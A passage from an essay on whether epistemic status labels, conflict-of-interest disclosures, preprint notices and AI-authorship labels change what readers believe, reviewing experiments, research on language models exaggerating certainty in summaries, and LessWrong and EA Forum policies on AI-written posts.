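In the main experiment, 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University took the role of adviser or estimator. Estimators guessed the value of the coins in six jars, after seeing each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Advisers examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read. Estimators in all three groups earned more for accurate guesses. In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately. In the other two,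 advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and in one of these the estimator saw a note disclosing this in large bold type under the suggestion. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average per jar | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
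| Suggestion minus adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $2.50 more, but the advice had risen by $4. They made larger errors and earned less, although the difference in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People tend to underestimate the value of coins in a jar, so some exaggeration happened to offset this, and the average guess under disclosure was almost exactly right. Individual guesses were so scattered, however, that the typical error still grew.

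Cain describes a second experiment that avoided this problem by using house prices, which people judge better. It had 261 participants, the pairs stayed together for four rounds, and the advisers had to copy out the disclosure by hand. The four houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers rewarded for accuracy suggested about $204,000. Those rewarded for high guesses suggested $236,137 when nobody disclosed the conflict and $255,394 when they disclosed it themselves.

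Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined two possible causes. One is moral licensing, in which advisers feel less obliged to restrain themselves once the other person has been warned. The other is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers inflate their advice because they expect the other person to discount it.

In a direct replication of the house-price study, Sunita Sah again found that advisers gave more biased advice with disclosure. She found little or no effect on the estimates of the people they advised, but when she pooled her data with the original study's, those people were financially worse off with disclosure.

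Other experiments have found the opposite. Sah's *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (2019) showed that disclosure can reduce bias when advisers think the norm is to put clients first, and increase it when they think the norm is to look after themselves. Cain and Banker's *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020) discusses two more experiments, in which disclosure helped because advisers had a reputation to protect or because clients could punish them. Cain and Banker object that the advisers in these experiments knew the true value within a narrow range, so any estimate outside it was plainly a lie. Real advisers are more often unintentionally biased, and nobody can prove it. Concern for reputation may also restrain advisers without disclosure. Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reports a coin-jar experiment with advisers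 who had reputations to protect, and concludes that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

Moral licensing could easily affect someone writing an epistemic status. An author who has labelled a post "exploratory" may skip a check, feeling that readers have been warned. Strategic exaggeration applies less well, because it requires an author who wants readers to believe a claim more strongly than they should. The experiment gave advisers that motive by paying them up to $5.50 for a guess that was far too high. A blogger who wants attention may have a similar motive, but it is much weaker in someone who wants to find out whether an idea is right.

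Confidence labels also contain more useful information than these disclosures did. The estimators learned that their advisers had a reason to push their estimates upward, but not how far the advisers had pushed. Readers who see a claim labelled "60%" know roughly how much to believe it. The experimenters imposed the disclosures, while bloggers choose their own labels and face comments afterwards. None of the participants labelled their own confidence, so the experiments make false assurance more plausible without showing how common it is among bloggers.

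A vague label such as "usual caveats apply" is closer to the disclosures that failed, and it probably works no better. In an unpublished experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated figures such as the population of the United States. They first saw a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some then read a warning that it came from someone who wanted a high answer, or a low one. Others read that it was random, or that its source "may have been trying" to influence them one way or another. The suggested figures strongly influenced the students' answers, and the type of warning made no significant difference.

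The research applies most directly to authors who use their epistemic status to declare an interest, such as funding from the organisation they discuss. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018) tested short, conspicuous disclosures on blog posts in one field study and five experiments. Readers who saw a disclosure trusted the blogger more than those who didn't, apparently because they took it as a sign of expertise. The effect weakened when they stopped to think about the disclosure. An honest note about funding can therefore unintentionally lead readers to trust an author more than they perhaps should.

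Disclosure may also improve the behaviour of the people who disclose. Medical Xpress (2014) reported on three experiments, the first with 97 pairs estimating the number of dots on a grid. One of the researchers thought it an advantage to change advisers' behaviour, because this doesn't rely on consumers knowing what to do with a warning. Writers can benefit by writing the label last, after revising the text as though readers would never see the label, since many will encounter the claim elsewhere without it.

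### Hedge drift

Stefan Schubert uses the term "hedge drift" for the way qualifications disappear as people repeat a claim. Raemon quotes his account at length in *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse*. The title refers to a trick in which someone makes a bold claim (the bailey), retreats to a safer one (the motte) when challenged, and returns to the bold one once the critics have gone. In hedge drift, the author publishes the careful version and other people spread the bold one.

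The school post shows how this can happen without anyone lying. Suppose that its author, relying on the label, wrote in the body: "A nine o'clock start would raise exam marks." The label gave this a 60% chance and mentioned that the evidence was the abstract of one foreign study. The claim might then travel as follows:

1. A local newsletter reports: "A parent who has looked into the research says a nine o'clock start would raise exam marks."
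2. A reader tells a residents' group: "Research shows that later starts raise marks."
3. A leaflet for the school governors begins: "Later starts raise marks, so the school should open at nine."

The newsletter's editor repeated the parent's sentence accurately, but the label was lost because it wasn't in the sentence. After that, one abstract became "research", and the leaflet presented a prediction as a recommendation. If the author had written "One foreign study suggests that a nine o'clock start may raise marks", the editor would have had to change the sentence to remove the doubt, and might not have done so. This is the best argument for Worley's side. A label can still be useful when the text contains hedges, but it can't replace them.

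Schubert suspects that some authors welcome hedge drift because it spreads the exciting version of their claim while they defend only the cautious one. He argues that authors who can foresee it and prevent it fairly easily should try. One objection is that journalists would ignore careful scientists, whose titles would be long and dull, and write about careless ones instead. *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* applies the idea to short public statements about superintelligence. Critics of these statements fear that agreement with a simple sentence will be taken as support for a huge regulatory programme. Raemon has no full solution, but he wants people who propose such statements to be clear about the larger claim they are also making.

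### Qualifications lost in AI summaries

Language models now do much of this retelling. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for three changes, two of which resemble steps in the school example: dropping a quantity and generalising about a whole category, as in "parental warmth is protective"; moving a result from the past tense to the present; and turning a finding into a recommendation.

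DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened the conclusions of the texts they summarised in 26–73% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of medical articles as in human experts' summaries of the same articles. Asking for accuracy made overgeneralisation more common, while using the models' least random setting made it less common. The Claude models' summaries did not generalise significantly more or less than the original abstracts. The models tested are now old, and Peters and Chin-Yee assessed only whether the broader claims went beyond the source, not whether they were true.

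In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured certainty more directly, testing five newer or widely used models, several of them small. They asked the models to paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers or rewrite them as if for *The New York Times*, and had another model judge whether each new version sounded more or less certain. Paraphrasing alone changed the certainty of 37.5–64% of the sentences. Rewriting them as news changed up to 75%, with phrases like "Scientists have discovered" replacing more careful ones. Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

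They also tested sentences from radiology reports. In one, a radiologist had written that lung disease was among the possible explanations for extra space behind a patient's breastbone. A model's paraphrase attributed the space to the disease. Repeated paraphrasing made such changes more common. One Claude model had raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Instructions to preserve certainty reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

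Certainty is hard to measure, and the 129 people who checked a sample of these judgements often disagreed with one another. Even so, the judging model matched their average view better than a typical individual did. Humans exaggerate when retelling claims too. Belem and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that media coverage inflates around 30% of scientific findings.

The models may behave this way because they find sweeping statements more credible than people do. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compared how laypeople, experts and models rated scientific conclusions, including unqualified ones about whole categories, and the models gave higher ratings than either group of people. The models weren't always wrong to do so, since DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified its ratings with related findings or an existing consensus.

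Some of a paper's doubt can be missing from its abstract, before any model summarizes it. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a model rate how strongly authors stated their main result in different parts of about 14,000 papers from eight journals. In six of the journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion section and stronger in the abstract and the conclusion. A model that can read only the abstract, because the full paper is behind a paywall, therefore sees a more confident claim than the one in the discussion. Thelwall used one model and one publisher, so the pattern may differ elsewhere. He suggests that authors check that their abstracts convey the right degree of confidence. A blogger could similarly put the main doubt in the same sentence as the claim, in the title or opening paragraph.

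## Whether a label changes what readers believe

On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an effective-altruism group, the journalist Ezra Klein, a co-founder of the news site Vox, questioned how readers react to epistemic status labels. He appreciated that Scott Alexander and others sometimes put "epistemic status, 60%" above "5,000 words of super aggressive argumentation". But he wondered whether the label makes readers careful with the essay or persuades them that its author is "super rational and self-critical", so that they believe every word.

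Klein had also noticed that claims look more official in a chart. The economist Larry Summers was known in government for asking colleagues what probability they put on a claim, and Klein thought their invented figures made the claims sound more convincing. He made the same point about the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which has a table of best guesses about events for which there is no data. Klein accepted that writing down "1 in 30" can discipline an author, but many readers find it more persuasive than "a low but real chance".

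A label can affect both how strongly readers believe a claim and how much they trust its author, and one can rise while the other falls. Suppose a typical reader would be 80% sure of an essay's main claim without a label. If "60%" at the top lowers the reader's confidence to 65%, the label has worked, even if the reader also thinks better of the author. A sceptic who goes from 30% to 55% out of respect for the author's candour has also moved closer to the author's view. The label does harm if it raises the first reader's confidence from 80% to 90%.

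No one appears to have tested epistemic statuses on readers. Researchers could do so with a simple experiment, giving people the same forceful essay with no label, with "60%" or with "90%", then asking how likely they think its main claim is and how much they trust the author, both immediately and two weeks later. LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum have years of votes on posts, but nobody seems to have used them to compare posts with and without labels. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret because writers choose which posts to label. Chris Krycho, for example, planned to label his controversial posts, which would probably attract unusual votes even without labels. Votes also show whether people liked a post rather than whether they believed it.

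The available evidence comes from labels that do a similar job.

### Readers and the word "preprint"

A preprint is a scientific paper that its authors post online before peer review, in which outside experts check it for a journal. The word is a bit like a process claim, since it means the paper has not yet passed that check.

Wingen, Berkessel and Dohle (2022), in *Caution, Preprint!*, tested whether people who aren't scientists find research less credible when told it comes from a preprint. In their first experiment, 204 people in Germany read short descriptions of five findings, such as that poverty drains people's attention. Half were told that the findings came from preprints and half that they came from peer-reviewed articles. All five had appeared in *Nature* or *Science*. On a seven-point scale, average credibility was 4.09 for preprints and 4.24 for articles. The difference was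 0.18 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's ratings vary. Researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small, and this one could be due to chance. A second experiment with 466 Americans gave the same result.

People found preprint results less credible when the researchers explained what preprints and peer review are. In one of these experiments the gap was 0.70 standard deviations, so the average person in the preprint group found the results less credible than about three-quarters of the other group did. A fifth experiment, which the Association for Psychological Science summarises in *Methods*, found that a shorter explanation also lowered perceived credibility, whether it came from the preprint's authors or from someone else. A bare statement that preprints are not peer-reviewed had the same effect, which surprised the researchers.

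Wingen and colleagues checked 200 recent preprints and found that only 27.5% were labeled as preprints and only 15.5% mentioned that they had not been peer reviewed. None explained that peer review is a form of quality control.

Ratcliff, Fleerackers and colleagues (2023), in *Framing COVID-19 Preprint Research as Uncertain*, compared a preprint notice with hedges in the text. In April 2021, 415 American adults each read one of four versions of a news article, adapted from *Scientific American*, about whether people who get no side effects from a COVID-19 vaccine are still protected. Two versions called the research a preprint that outside experts had not yet evaluated, and the other two called it a study. One version in each pair hedged the findings with words like "may" and "could", and had the scientists admit that they didn't know why people react differently to the vaccine. The other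 used "shows" and "will".

The table gives the effects in standard deviations. A minus sign means a lower rating.

| What readers rated | Effect of hedges | Effect of the preprint notice |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the science | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Balance of the article | −0.29 | −0.01 |
| Trustworthiness of the article | −0.24 | 0.01 |
| Competence of the scientists | −0.22 | 0.01 |
| Trustworthiness of the scientists | −0.22 | 0.09 |
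| Attitude to the vaccine | −0.21 | −0.03 |
| Intention to get the vaccine | −0.21 | 0.11 |

All the effects of hedging, and none of the effects of the notice, were statistically significant. Hedging made readers less sure of the science, as it should, but it also lowered their opinion of the vaccine itself. This happened even though the hedges were about what side effects indicate, and every version included a scientist's assurance that people without side effects needn't worry. A blogger who expresses doubt about one claim may similarly lead readers to doubt the claims around it.

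### Noticing a label and understanding it

Whether a notice works probably depends more on its surroundings than on whether it comes with an explanation. The notice that failed in Ratcliff's experiment included a brief explanation, while the one that succeeded in Wingen's fifth experiment was one bare statement. In Wingen's first experiment, whose design the second largely followed, participants saw little besides a short description and its source, and the researchers asked them directly how credible the result was. Ratcliff's participants came across the notice in a full news article with plenty else to think about. The hedges in that article were hard to miss because they were part of the claims. An epistemic status above 5,000 words of argument is much more like Ratcliff's notice than Wingen's.

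*The effect of news labels on perceived credibility* (Peacock, Masullo and Stroud, 2022) reports two online experiments with labels on news stories. Readers paid little attention to the labels, which made no difference to how credible they thought the stories were. In the second experiment, people remembered a label better if it explained what type of story they were reading.

Ratcliff's group wondered whether their notice had been too subtle, and whether the stronger hedges had distracted readers from it. In *Preprints in COVID-19 news coverage*, Wicke, Ratcliff and colleagues (2025) therefore used a more detailed notice and weaker hedges. They gave an article about booster vaccines to 431 American adults and, in a separate study, to 837 students. This time they also asked participants whether they had seen the notice.

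The notice made both groups more likely to agree that the article had disclosed the study's status, but the effect was much larger among students. On a five-point scale, their average agreement rose from 2.72 to 3.74, while the general public's rose from 3.20 to 3.56. The 3.20 is odd because those readers' article contained no such notice, yet on average they leaned slightly towards agreeing that it did. The notice made students less sure of the science, by about 0.3 standard deviations, but had no such effect on the public. Hedges made the public slightly less sure and left students' views about the same. Neither the notice nor the hedges directly changed how much either group trusted the scientists or the article.

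Among the general public, the more strongly people reported seeing a notice, the more certain they thought the science was (a correlation of 0.20), which looks like the reaction that worried Klein. Among students, the correlation was about as strong but negative. But the public's result may be partly an artefact of the questionnaire. People reported both things by agreeing with statements, such as that the evidence seemed "settled", so anyone inclined to agree with everything would have reported both a notice and high certainty.

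Ratcliff and colleagues (2025), in *Using Preprint Sources in Science News*, found something similar in another experiment with American adults. Calling the research a preprint had no overall effect on credibility, but people who noticed the disclosure found the reporting and the scientists more credible. Among Republicans, the disclosure also lowered credibility where it made the science seem uncertain. These results are suggestive, but the researchers could only randomly assign which article people read and couldn't control who noticed the disclosure. People who read closely enough to notice it may already trust scientists more.

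Readers may also not understand the label. When Ratcliff and colleagues asked participants in the 2023 study what "preprint" means, only a quarter gave an answer that matched any part of the usual definition. One person thought it meant an article that had yet to appear in all the mainstream media. Reading the version with the explanation didn't noticeably improve the answers. A larger study collected 1,702 definitions from students and the public. According to a review on PREreview, a site where researchers comment on preprints, it also found that only a minority understood the term and that brief definitions in articles may not help much. In the University of Georgia article *People don't know what a preprint is. Here's why that matters*, Alice Fleerackers, one of the researchers on the 2023 study, said that labelling research as a preprint "doesn't seem to move the needle", even with a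 short definition.

Participants who defined the word correctly reacted to the notice no differently from the rest, so knowing the word wasn't enough either. Readers also have to work out what it implies about the findings. A journalist could tell them directly that the findings may change once other scientists check them, which is roughly what the researchers recommend.

"Epistemic status: exploratory" is even harder for a newcomer to understand than "preprint". The Effective Altruism Forum explainer suggests linking the phrase to a definition, but that helps only readers who click, and Klein said in the same interview that most people on Twitter don't click on links. It is safer to write "I'm still exploring this idea and could easily be wrong about the costs."

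### Doubt and trust

Writers may worry that readers will trust them less if they admit doubt. People tend to treat a speaker's confidence as a sign of competence, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. If this were the only effect, writing "60%" would make an author look less competent, and Klein would have little reason to worry.

Research on how audiences react to doubt is mixed. According to Ratcliff and colleagues, a 2020 review by Gustafson and Rice found that the reaction depends on the kind of doubt. Audiences react badly to news that experts disagree, but neutrally or favourably when the doubt comes from gaps in knowledge or from the fact that early results are always tentative. *How Hedges Impact Persuasion*, by the marketing researchers Demi Oba and Jonah Berger, disputes the common assumption that hedges always make a message less persuasive.

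Readers' trust also depends on who admits the doubt. In several studies of news about medical research, mostly on cancer, hedged articles seemed more trustworthy to readers than unhedged ones, but only when the doubts came from the scientists who had done the work. Ratcliff and colleagues suggest that the same doubts from outside scientists may have looked like disagreement. This is encouraging for bloggers, because their epistemic statuses are about their own work. An author who knows that experts disagree should still mention it, even if readers trust the article less as a result.

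Vaccines during the pandemic may have been a special case. Ratcliff and colleagues note that studies of hedging about COVID-19 mostly found neutral or unfavourable reactions, perhaps because people were already overwhelmed by uncertainty. In the booster study, in late 2021, hedging no longer reduced trust, though the hedges were also milder.

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, compared verbal statements of uncertainty with numerical ranges in four experiments and a field test on the BBC News website. They used short news-style texts on subjects that included climate change and immigration. Verbal statements reduced trust in the figures, while numerical ranges had only a minor effect. People's existing beliefs affected how far they trusted the facts, but not how they responded to the uncertainty.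 Later researchers give different accounts of the effect on how people viewed the source. Teigen and Juanchich (2024), in *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?*, report that trust in the source didn't fall, while Ratcliff and colleagues cite lower ratings of the journalist's trustworthiness and the statistician's competence.

This is another small reason for an author to write "about 60%" rather than "there is some uncertainty here". However, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023) reports that reactions to numerical uncertainty vary between countries, and the evidence conflicts on whether people trust very wide ranges less than narrow ones.

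Numbers can also make an author look surer than they are, as Klein suspected. Teigen and Juanchich cite research in which people judged speakers who used precise numbers to be more confident than those who used round ones. An author who writes "about 60%" is therefore less likely to seem overconfident than one who writes "63%".

Labels that claim high confidence can also backfire by making a claim seem less trustworthy. Teigen and Juanchich ran nine studies with 2,784 people to compare plain statements with ones marked as certain. In the first, 320 people imagined two men in a pub. One said the distance to a nearby town was 50 miles. The other, asked about a different town, said he was certain it was 50 miles away. Most people (58%) thought the man who simply stated the distance was more confident. Across the studies, people often found "certain" claims less trustworthy than plain ones, and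 "I am certain" less credible than "it is certain".

People don't usually say they are certain it is raining unless someone disputes it, which is probably why the word "certain" can alert people to a possible disagreement, or suggest that the speaker is relying on judgement instead of evidence. The label "Epistemic status: certain" might therefore make readers doubt a claim they would otherwise have accepted. That doubt may be appropriate if the claim is open to dispute. But an author who wants to convey high confidence will probably do better to describe the evidence.

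### Forgetting the label

Even a label that works at first may lose its effect. A school governor might read that later starts have a 60% chance of improving exam marks, and a month later remember only that later starts improve exam marks. Psychologists call this kind of delayed increase in persuasion the sleeper effect. Someone reads a persuasive message along with a reason to discount it, such as an unreliable source, and at first the reason makes the message less persuasive. Later they stop connecting the reason with the message, and the message persuades them more than it did on the first day.

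For a long time, researchers struggled to produce the sleeper effect. Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988) ran 16 experiments and repeated an earlier one to find out when it occurs. They produced it reliably when people noted the important arguments in the message, received the reason for doubt after the message, and then immediately rated how trustworthy the communicator was. A meta-analysis by Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) also found a stronger effect when the reason for doubt came last. The effect was also stronger in people with more ability or motivation to think about the message, so careful readers are susceptible too.

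*The continued influence effect and situation models* offers an explanation of why the order might matter. People build a mental picture of events as they read. If they know beforehand that a source is unreliable, they can allow for this as they build the picture. If they learn it afterwards, they store it separately, and its connection with the picture fades. The researchers allowed 45 minutes for this fading in their experiment, so it may take much less than a month.

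Warnings on fake news face the same problem. In *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, researchers found that the warnings helped briefly, but partisan bias returned with time. They point out that someone who has seen a false story with a warning may see it again without one, for instance when a friend sends it to them.

Unlike these warnings, an epistemic status is rarely a reason to reject a claim. Readers who forget a "false" label can end up believing something untrue. If they forget "60%", their confidence moves back towards what it would have been without the label, which in Klein's example is probably high. A reader may also forget a label's wording but still remember the post as an idea to play with, if that is how they first read it.

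### Placing and repeating the label

Research on the sleeper effect supports putting an epistemic status at the top, where it usually goes. Readers who see it there can take it into account as they read each argument. Putting a disclaimer at the end is close to the order in which Pratkanis and colleagues could reliably produce the effect, and readers who stop halfway never see the disclaimer. Chris Leong's practice of putting the note after the first paragraph should keep most of the advantage if the argument hasn't started by then.

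Psychologists have tested whether warning people in advance stops them from relying on claims that are later retracted. A specific warning, which described how such claims continue to influence people, reduced this reliance but didn't eliminate it. A general reminder that facts aren't always properly checked had less effect. Among epistemic status labels, "usual caveats apply" is like the general reminder, and "I read only the abstract of the study on exam marks" is like the specific warning.

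A label at the top is also easy to miss, and Ratcliff's 2023 experiment suggests that the doubt needs to appear again in the claim itself. It also belongs in the conclusion, where many readers probably look for something to remember or quote. The school post might end: "I'm confident that pupils would sleep more. I think their marks would improve as well, but I'd put that at only about 60%." Separating the stronger claim from the weaker one may help stop doubt about marks from spreading to sleep. It might not stop it completely, since every version of Ratcliff's article included an explicit reassurance that failed to protect attitudes to the vaccine.

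Repeating the doubt in these places adds only a sentence or two to a post. Doing so in every paragraph would tire readers, and nobody has shown that it would work better.

### Readers who know the author

Participants in these experiments mostly read one text by someone they didn't know and answered questions straight away. Regular readers of a blog, by contrast, know what "epistemic status" means and may have seen the author use it many times. If the author has published enough dated predictions, readers may also have a sense of how well calibrated the author is.

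Regular readers of rationalist blogs probably also like caveats more than most people do. Ratcliff and colleagues measured this preference with statements such as "I like it when the caveats of a scientific study are fully explained." In their 2023 experiment, hedging reduced trust in the scientists only among the roughly 40% of participants who liked caveats least. In an earlier study on a less fraught medical topic, hedging increased trust in the scientists and the article among the fifth of participants who liked caveats most, and reduced it among the fifth who liked them least.

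Klein may therefore be right that an audience like Scott Alexander's trusts an author more for admitting doubt. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson similarly found that disclosing a conflict of interest can increase trust in a blogger. But readers who trust the author more may still be cautious about the claim. In the 2023 experiment, hedging made the science seem less certain, and this effect did not differ significantly with how much people liked caveats. Hedging did improve attitudes to the vaccine among the 9% of participants who believed most strongly that medical knowledge keeps changing, the one exception to the general pattern.

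That experiment tested hedges inside an article, whereas Klein was describing a modest number above a confidently written essay. Readers who see "epistemic status" above every post may also learn to skip it, as quanticle had largely done on LessWrong, but no experiment has followed readers long enough to test this. A blogger with a few thousand visitors could begin to measure the label's effect by showing it to a random half of them and asking everyone, at the end of the post, how likely its main claim is to be true.

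## Labels that say a text was written by AI

djradon suggested adding a "Machine-Generated" status to LessWrong's menu. This status describes where the words came from, whereas settings like "Exploratory" describe the author's attitude to them. A notice that AI wrote all or part of a text is an authorship label, and it doesn't show how likely the text is to be true or whether anyone checked it.

Imagine two more posts about starting school at nine o'clock. One parent reads the studies, gives a language model the findings to write up, and checks every sentence against the studies. All the claims are correct. The other parent asks a language model what the research shows, believes the answer and puts it into their own words without reading any of the studies. The answer was wrong about exam marks, so the post is too. An accurate authorship label would appear only on the first post, so a school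 governor who relied on it to decide which parent to trust would choose the wrong one. An epistemic status would be more useful, because the first parent could write "I checked every sentence against four studies" and the second "I asked a chatbot and haven't read the studies myself."

### LessWrong's marked blocks

LessWrong adopted a policy on AI writing in 2025 because more and more posts looked as if a language model had written them. One moderator counted four or five such submissions a day and thought them much worse than the rest. Established users could use AI to help them write if they added significant value and vouched for everything in the result. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least a minute on every 50 words. They also had to leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. They could include unedited AI text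 in a labelled, collapsible section, provided the post made sense without it.

Most of these rules were about checking, so anyone who published a post was implicitly claiming to have done it. But moderators could see only a post's style, not whether its writer had checked the facts. They later admitted that the style rule had worked as a ban, which they enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on existing ones. The style rule was also hard on people writing in a second language. One complained that the site wanted clear, polished English that didn't sound like AI, which was difficult even for someone who could explain academic work fluently.

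In 2026 LessWrong replaced these rules with marked blocks for AI-written text, each headed with the name of the model. The moderators wanted readers to be able to keep assuming that a post is its author's own testimony. If a reader asked an author why they were so confident in a claim, the moderators didn't want the author to answer that they hadn't written that sentence and weren't very confident in it.

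They noted that AI editing often adds qualifiers and swaps words in ways that change the meaning, and that authors easily miss this. The model may therefore have added a "probably" that the author didn't write, or removed one that the author did. In this respect an authorship label does help readers judge how confident the author is, because it warns them that the hedges may not be the author's.

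The table shows where the moderators drew the line, including clarifications they made in the comments.

| How the author produced the text | Does it go in a block? |
|---|---|
| A person wrote it and AI edited it lightly | No |
| A person dictated it and AI transcribed it with light editing | No |
| A person wrote it using facts or arguments that AI found | No |
| A person wrote it and AI revised it substantially | Yes |
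| AI wrote it and a person revised it | Yes |
| AI wrote all of it | Yes |

Under LessWrong's policy, light editing means changes to a few scattered sentences. Text belongs in a block if a model rewrote several sentences in a row or added paragraphs. The footnote on cases in between reads only, "We'll know it when we see it." Authors can adopt a useful term from a chatbot, but not whole phrases. In a later version of the policy, LessWrong added that people who aren't fluent in English should write in their own language and ask a model for a word-for-word translation. It also noted that AI text from first-time users is almost completely banned.

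The second parent's post falls in the third row of the table, so it needs no block. Some users thought this was backwards. One cared far more about whether AI had supplied the facts than whether it had supplied the words, and suggested flagging AI-produced facts that nobody had independently verified. Another replied that publishing unverified facts was ordinary bad research, no different from careless googling. The first user partly agreed, but thought that many people overestimate the models they use and so publish more confident errors than they used to.

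A post about solar storms that the moderators had featured came up as an example of AI-assisted research gone wrong. The user Jeffrey Heninger had shown it to an expert and reported that its plasma physics was "mostly wrong". A moderator who had defended featuring the post tentatively accepted that it had more errors than they would have liked, but still thought that its main thesis was fine and that critics were wrong to focus on the use of AI. The policy wouldn't have required a block for research that the author had written up in their own words, even if AI had caused every error.

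### Authors judging their own use of AI

Neel Nanda, who researches the inner workings of AI models, often dictates a rough draft, has the model Gemini rewrite it in the style of his earlier writing, and then edits the result. He worried that he would have to put several of his popular posts in blocks, and proposed that authors instead choose a tag from a scale of AI involvement. A moderator answered that "50% AI written" would not help a reader work out whether "I was surprised by X" described something the author had really felt.

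Nanda then suggested a statement that he stood by a piece as much as if he had written it himself. This is much closer to an epistemic status. The moderator agreed that it was roughly the right standard, but people were surprisingly bad at judging whether they met it. New users made this claim daily above poor AI text, and well-regarded users also got it wrong, though less often. Nanda's own posts were fine, partly because the site's AI detector had scored all four at zero.

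Another commenter dictated two-thirds of a long series and had Claude clean up the transcript. At first they said the result seemed no worse than their normal writing. They later said the cleaned-up transcripts were "basically useless" and that they were rewriting everything by hand. They mostly blamed their dictation, which had made sense to them but wouldn't have been detailed enough for anyone else. Their first report was sincere, but readers who relied on it would have been misled about the quality of the text.

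### Blocks that readers didn't notice

LessWrong showed AI text in a different, sans-serif font, with markers at the start and end. Many readers didn't notice. Some thought only the paragraph labelled with the model's name came from AI. One was about to complain that the announcement broke its own rule by including unmarked AI text, then realised the text was in a marked block. Gwern's site had already tried the same contrast between fonts to mark editors' insertions. Everyone involved liked the idea, but even the person behind it often failed to notice the change, and the site switched to a typewriter-style font.

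One user who read LessWrong through a feed reader couldn't see the label. The site stored it in the page's formatting code, which the feed reader ignored, so the AI's paragraphs looked like all the others. The user asked LessWrong to put the label in the text itself.

One moderator replied to such complaints that the blocks were subtle on purpose, because large, obtrusive ones would discourage authors from using them. The blocks were meant to let curious readers find out within five seconds where a passage came from. Several commenters gave authors reason to worry. Nanda expected to read a block as "high probability of slop", another user mostly skipped them, and a third joked that they would show him whom to ignore. Authors therefore lose more by labelling honestly when more readers notice the label and treat it as a sign of poor quality. The moderators didn't rely on honesty alone, and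 said they would automatically reject posts whose unmarked text scored too high on their detector.

### What happened when the EA Forum asked authors

The Effective Altruism Forum at first required authors to disclose at the top of a post that a language model had written some of the text. On 3 July 2026, it announced that it was dropping this requirement because authors had been getting the disclosures wrong (EA Forum, 2026). Some wrote disclosures when they hadn't used AI, or had used it only for research. Others published low-effort AI text under a note claiming that they had substantially edited the post and endorsed it.

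The needless disclosures seem to have come from caution. One commenter thought a default warning box was scaring people into reporting even copy-editing and feedback, and another disliked reading such notes at the start of post after post. If authors disclose a spelling check as prominently as a generated essay, readers learn little from a disclosure. Overstated disclosures are worse, because the author uses the label to make the text seem more reliable than it is. "I edited this substantially and endorse it" is a process claim, and readers who believe it will trust the post more than they would an unlabelled one.

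The Forum had in effect tested self-reported labels and abandoned them. The moderators didn't publish how many disclosures they examined or what share were wrong, so we can't tell how common dishonesty was. They had also been using Pangram, a commercial AI detector, to decide which posts needed a disclosure. An author who had rewritten a draft but left enough of the model's phrasing to trigger the detector may have seemed to be overstating their own contribution.

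Pangram now supplies the labels. The Forum scans each new post and assigns it to one of four bands:

- no label
- "Partly AI-written"
- "Mostly AI-written"
- "~Entirely AI Written"

The moderators set the boundaries leniently, expecting that some posts with a little AI text would get no label. They chose bands over exact scores so that they wouldn't depend on Pangram being, or staying, perfectly accurate. Authors can see their label while the post is a draft, and can write to the moderators to dispute it.

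The moderators called Pangram "remarkably accurate" based on their impression from using it, but gave no figures. Even a low error rate can matter when people write most of the posts. If AI wrote 100 of 1,000 posts, a detector that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the 900 human posts will label 99 posts, and nine of those labels, or one in eleven, will be wrong. Accuracy can also change as models change. A commenter on LessWrong's 2025 policy pointed out that an impressive result for detectors came from tests on mid-2024 chatbots, whose style developers had since begun to improve. Because the Forum shows authors their label in advance, someone could keep rewording a draft until the label disappears, without checking any facts.

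A detector scores wording, so it can't replace the part of the old disclosures that would have been most useful if true, the assurance that the author had checked the claims. For example, the Forum recommends using a model to find statistics on the laws about gestation crates, the narrow pens in which farmers keep pregnant pigs, if the author then checks the sources. It discourages doing this without checking. If an author who checked and an author who didn't both write up the figures in their own words, neither post should get a label.

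Two commenters disagreed about whether this was a flaw. One argued that a policy about who drafted the words doesn't cover people who follow an AI's faulty research, but does cover people who carefully check and rework AI drafts. The other thought they had a right to know whether they were talking to a person. This commenter was less concerned about the research because readers can assess an argument and vote on it, but can't tell whose words they are reading. This is a good reason to have authorship labels, and would be even if AI text were always correct, but it doesn't make the labels a guide to accuracy.

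### How readers react to an authorship label

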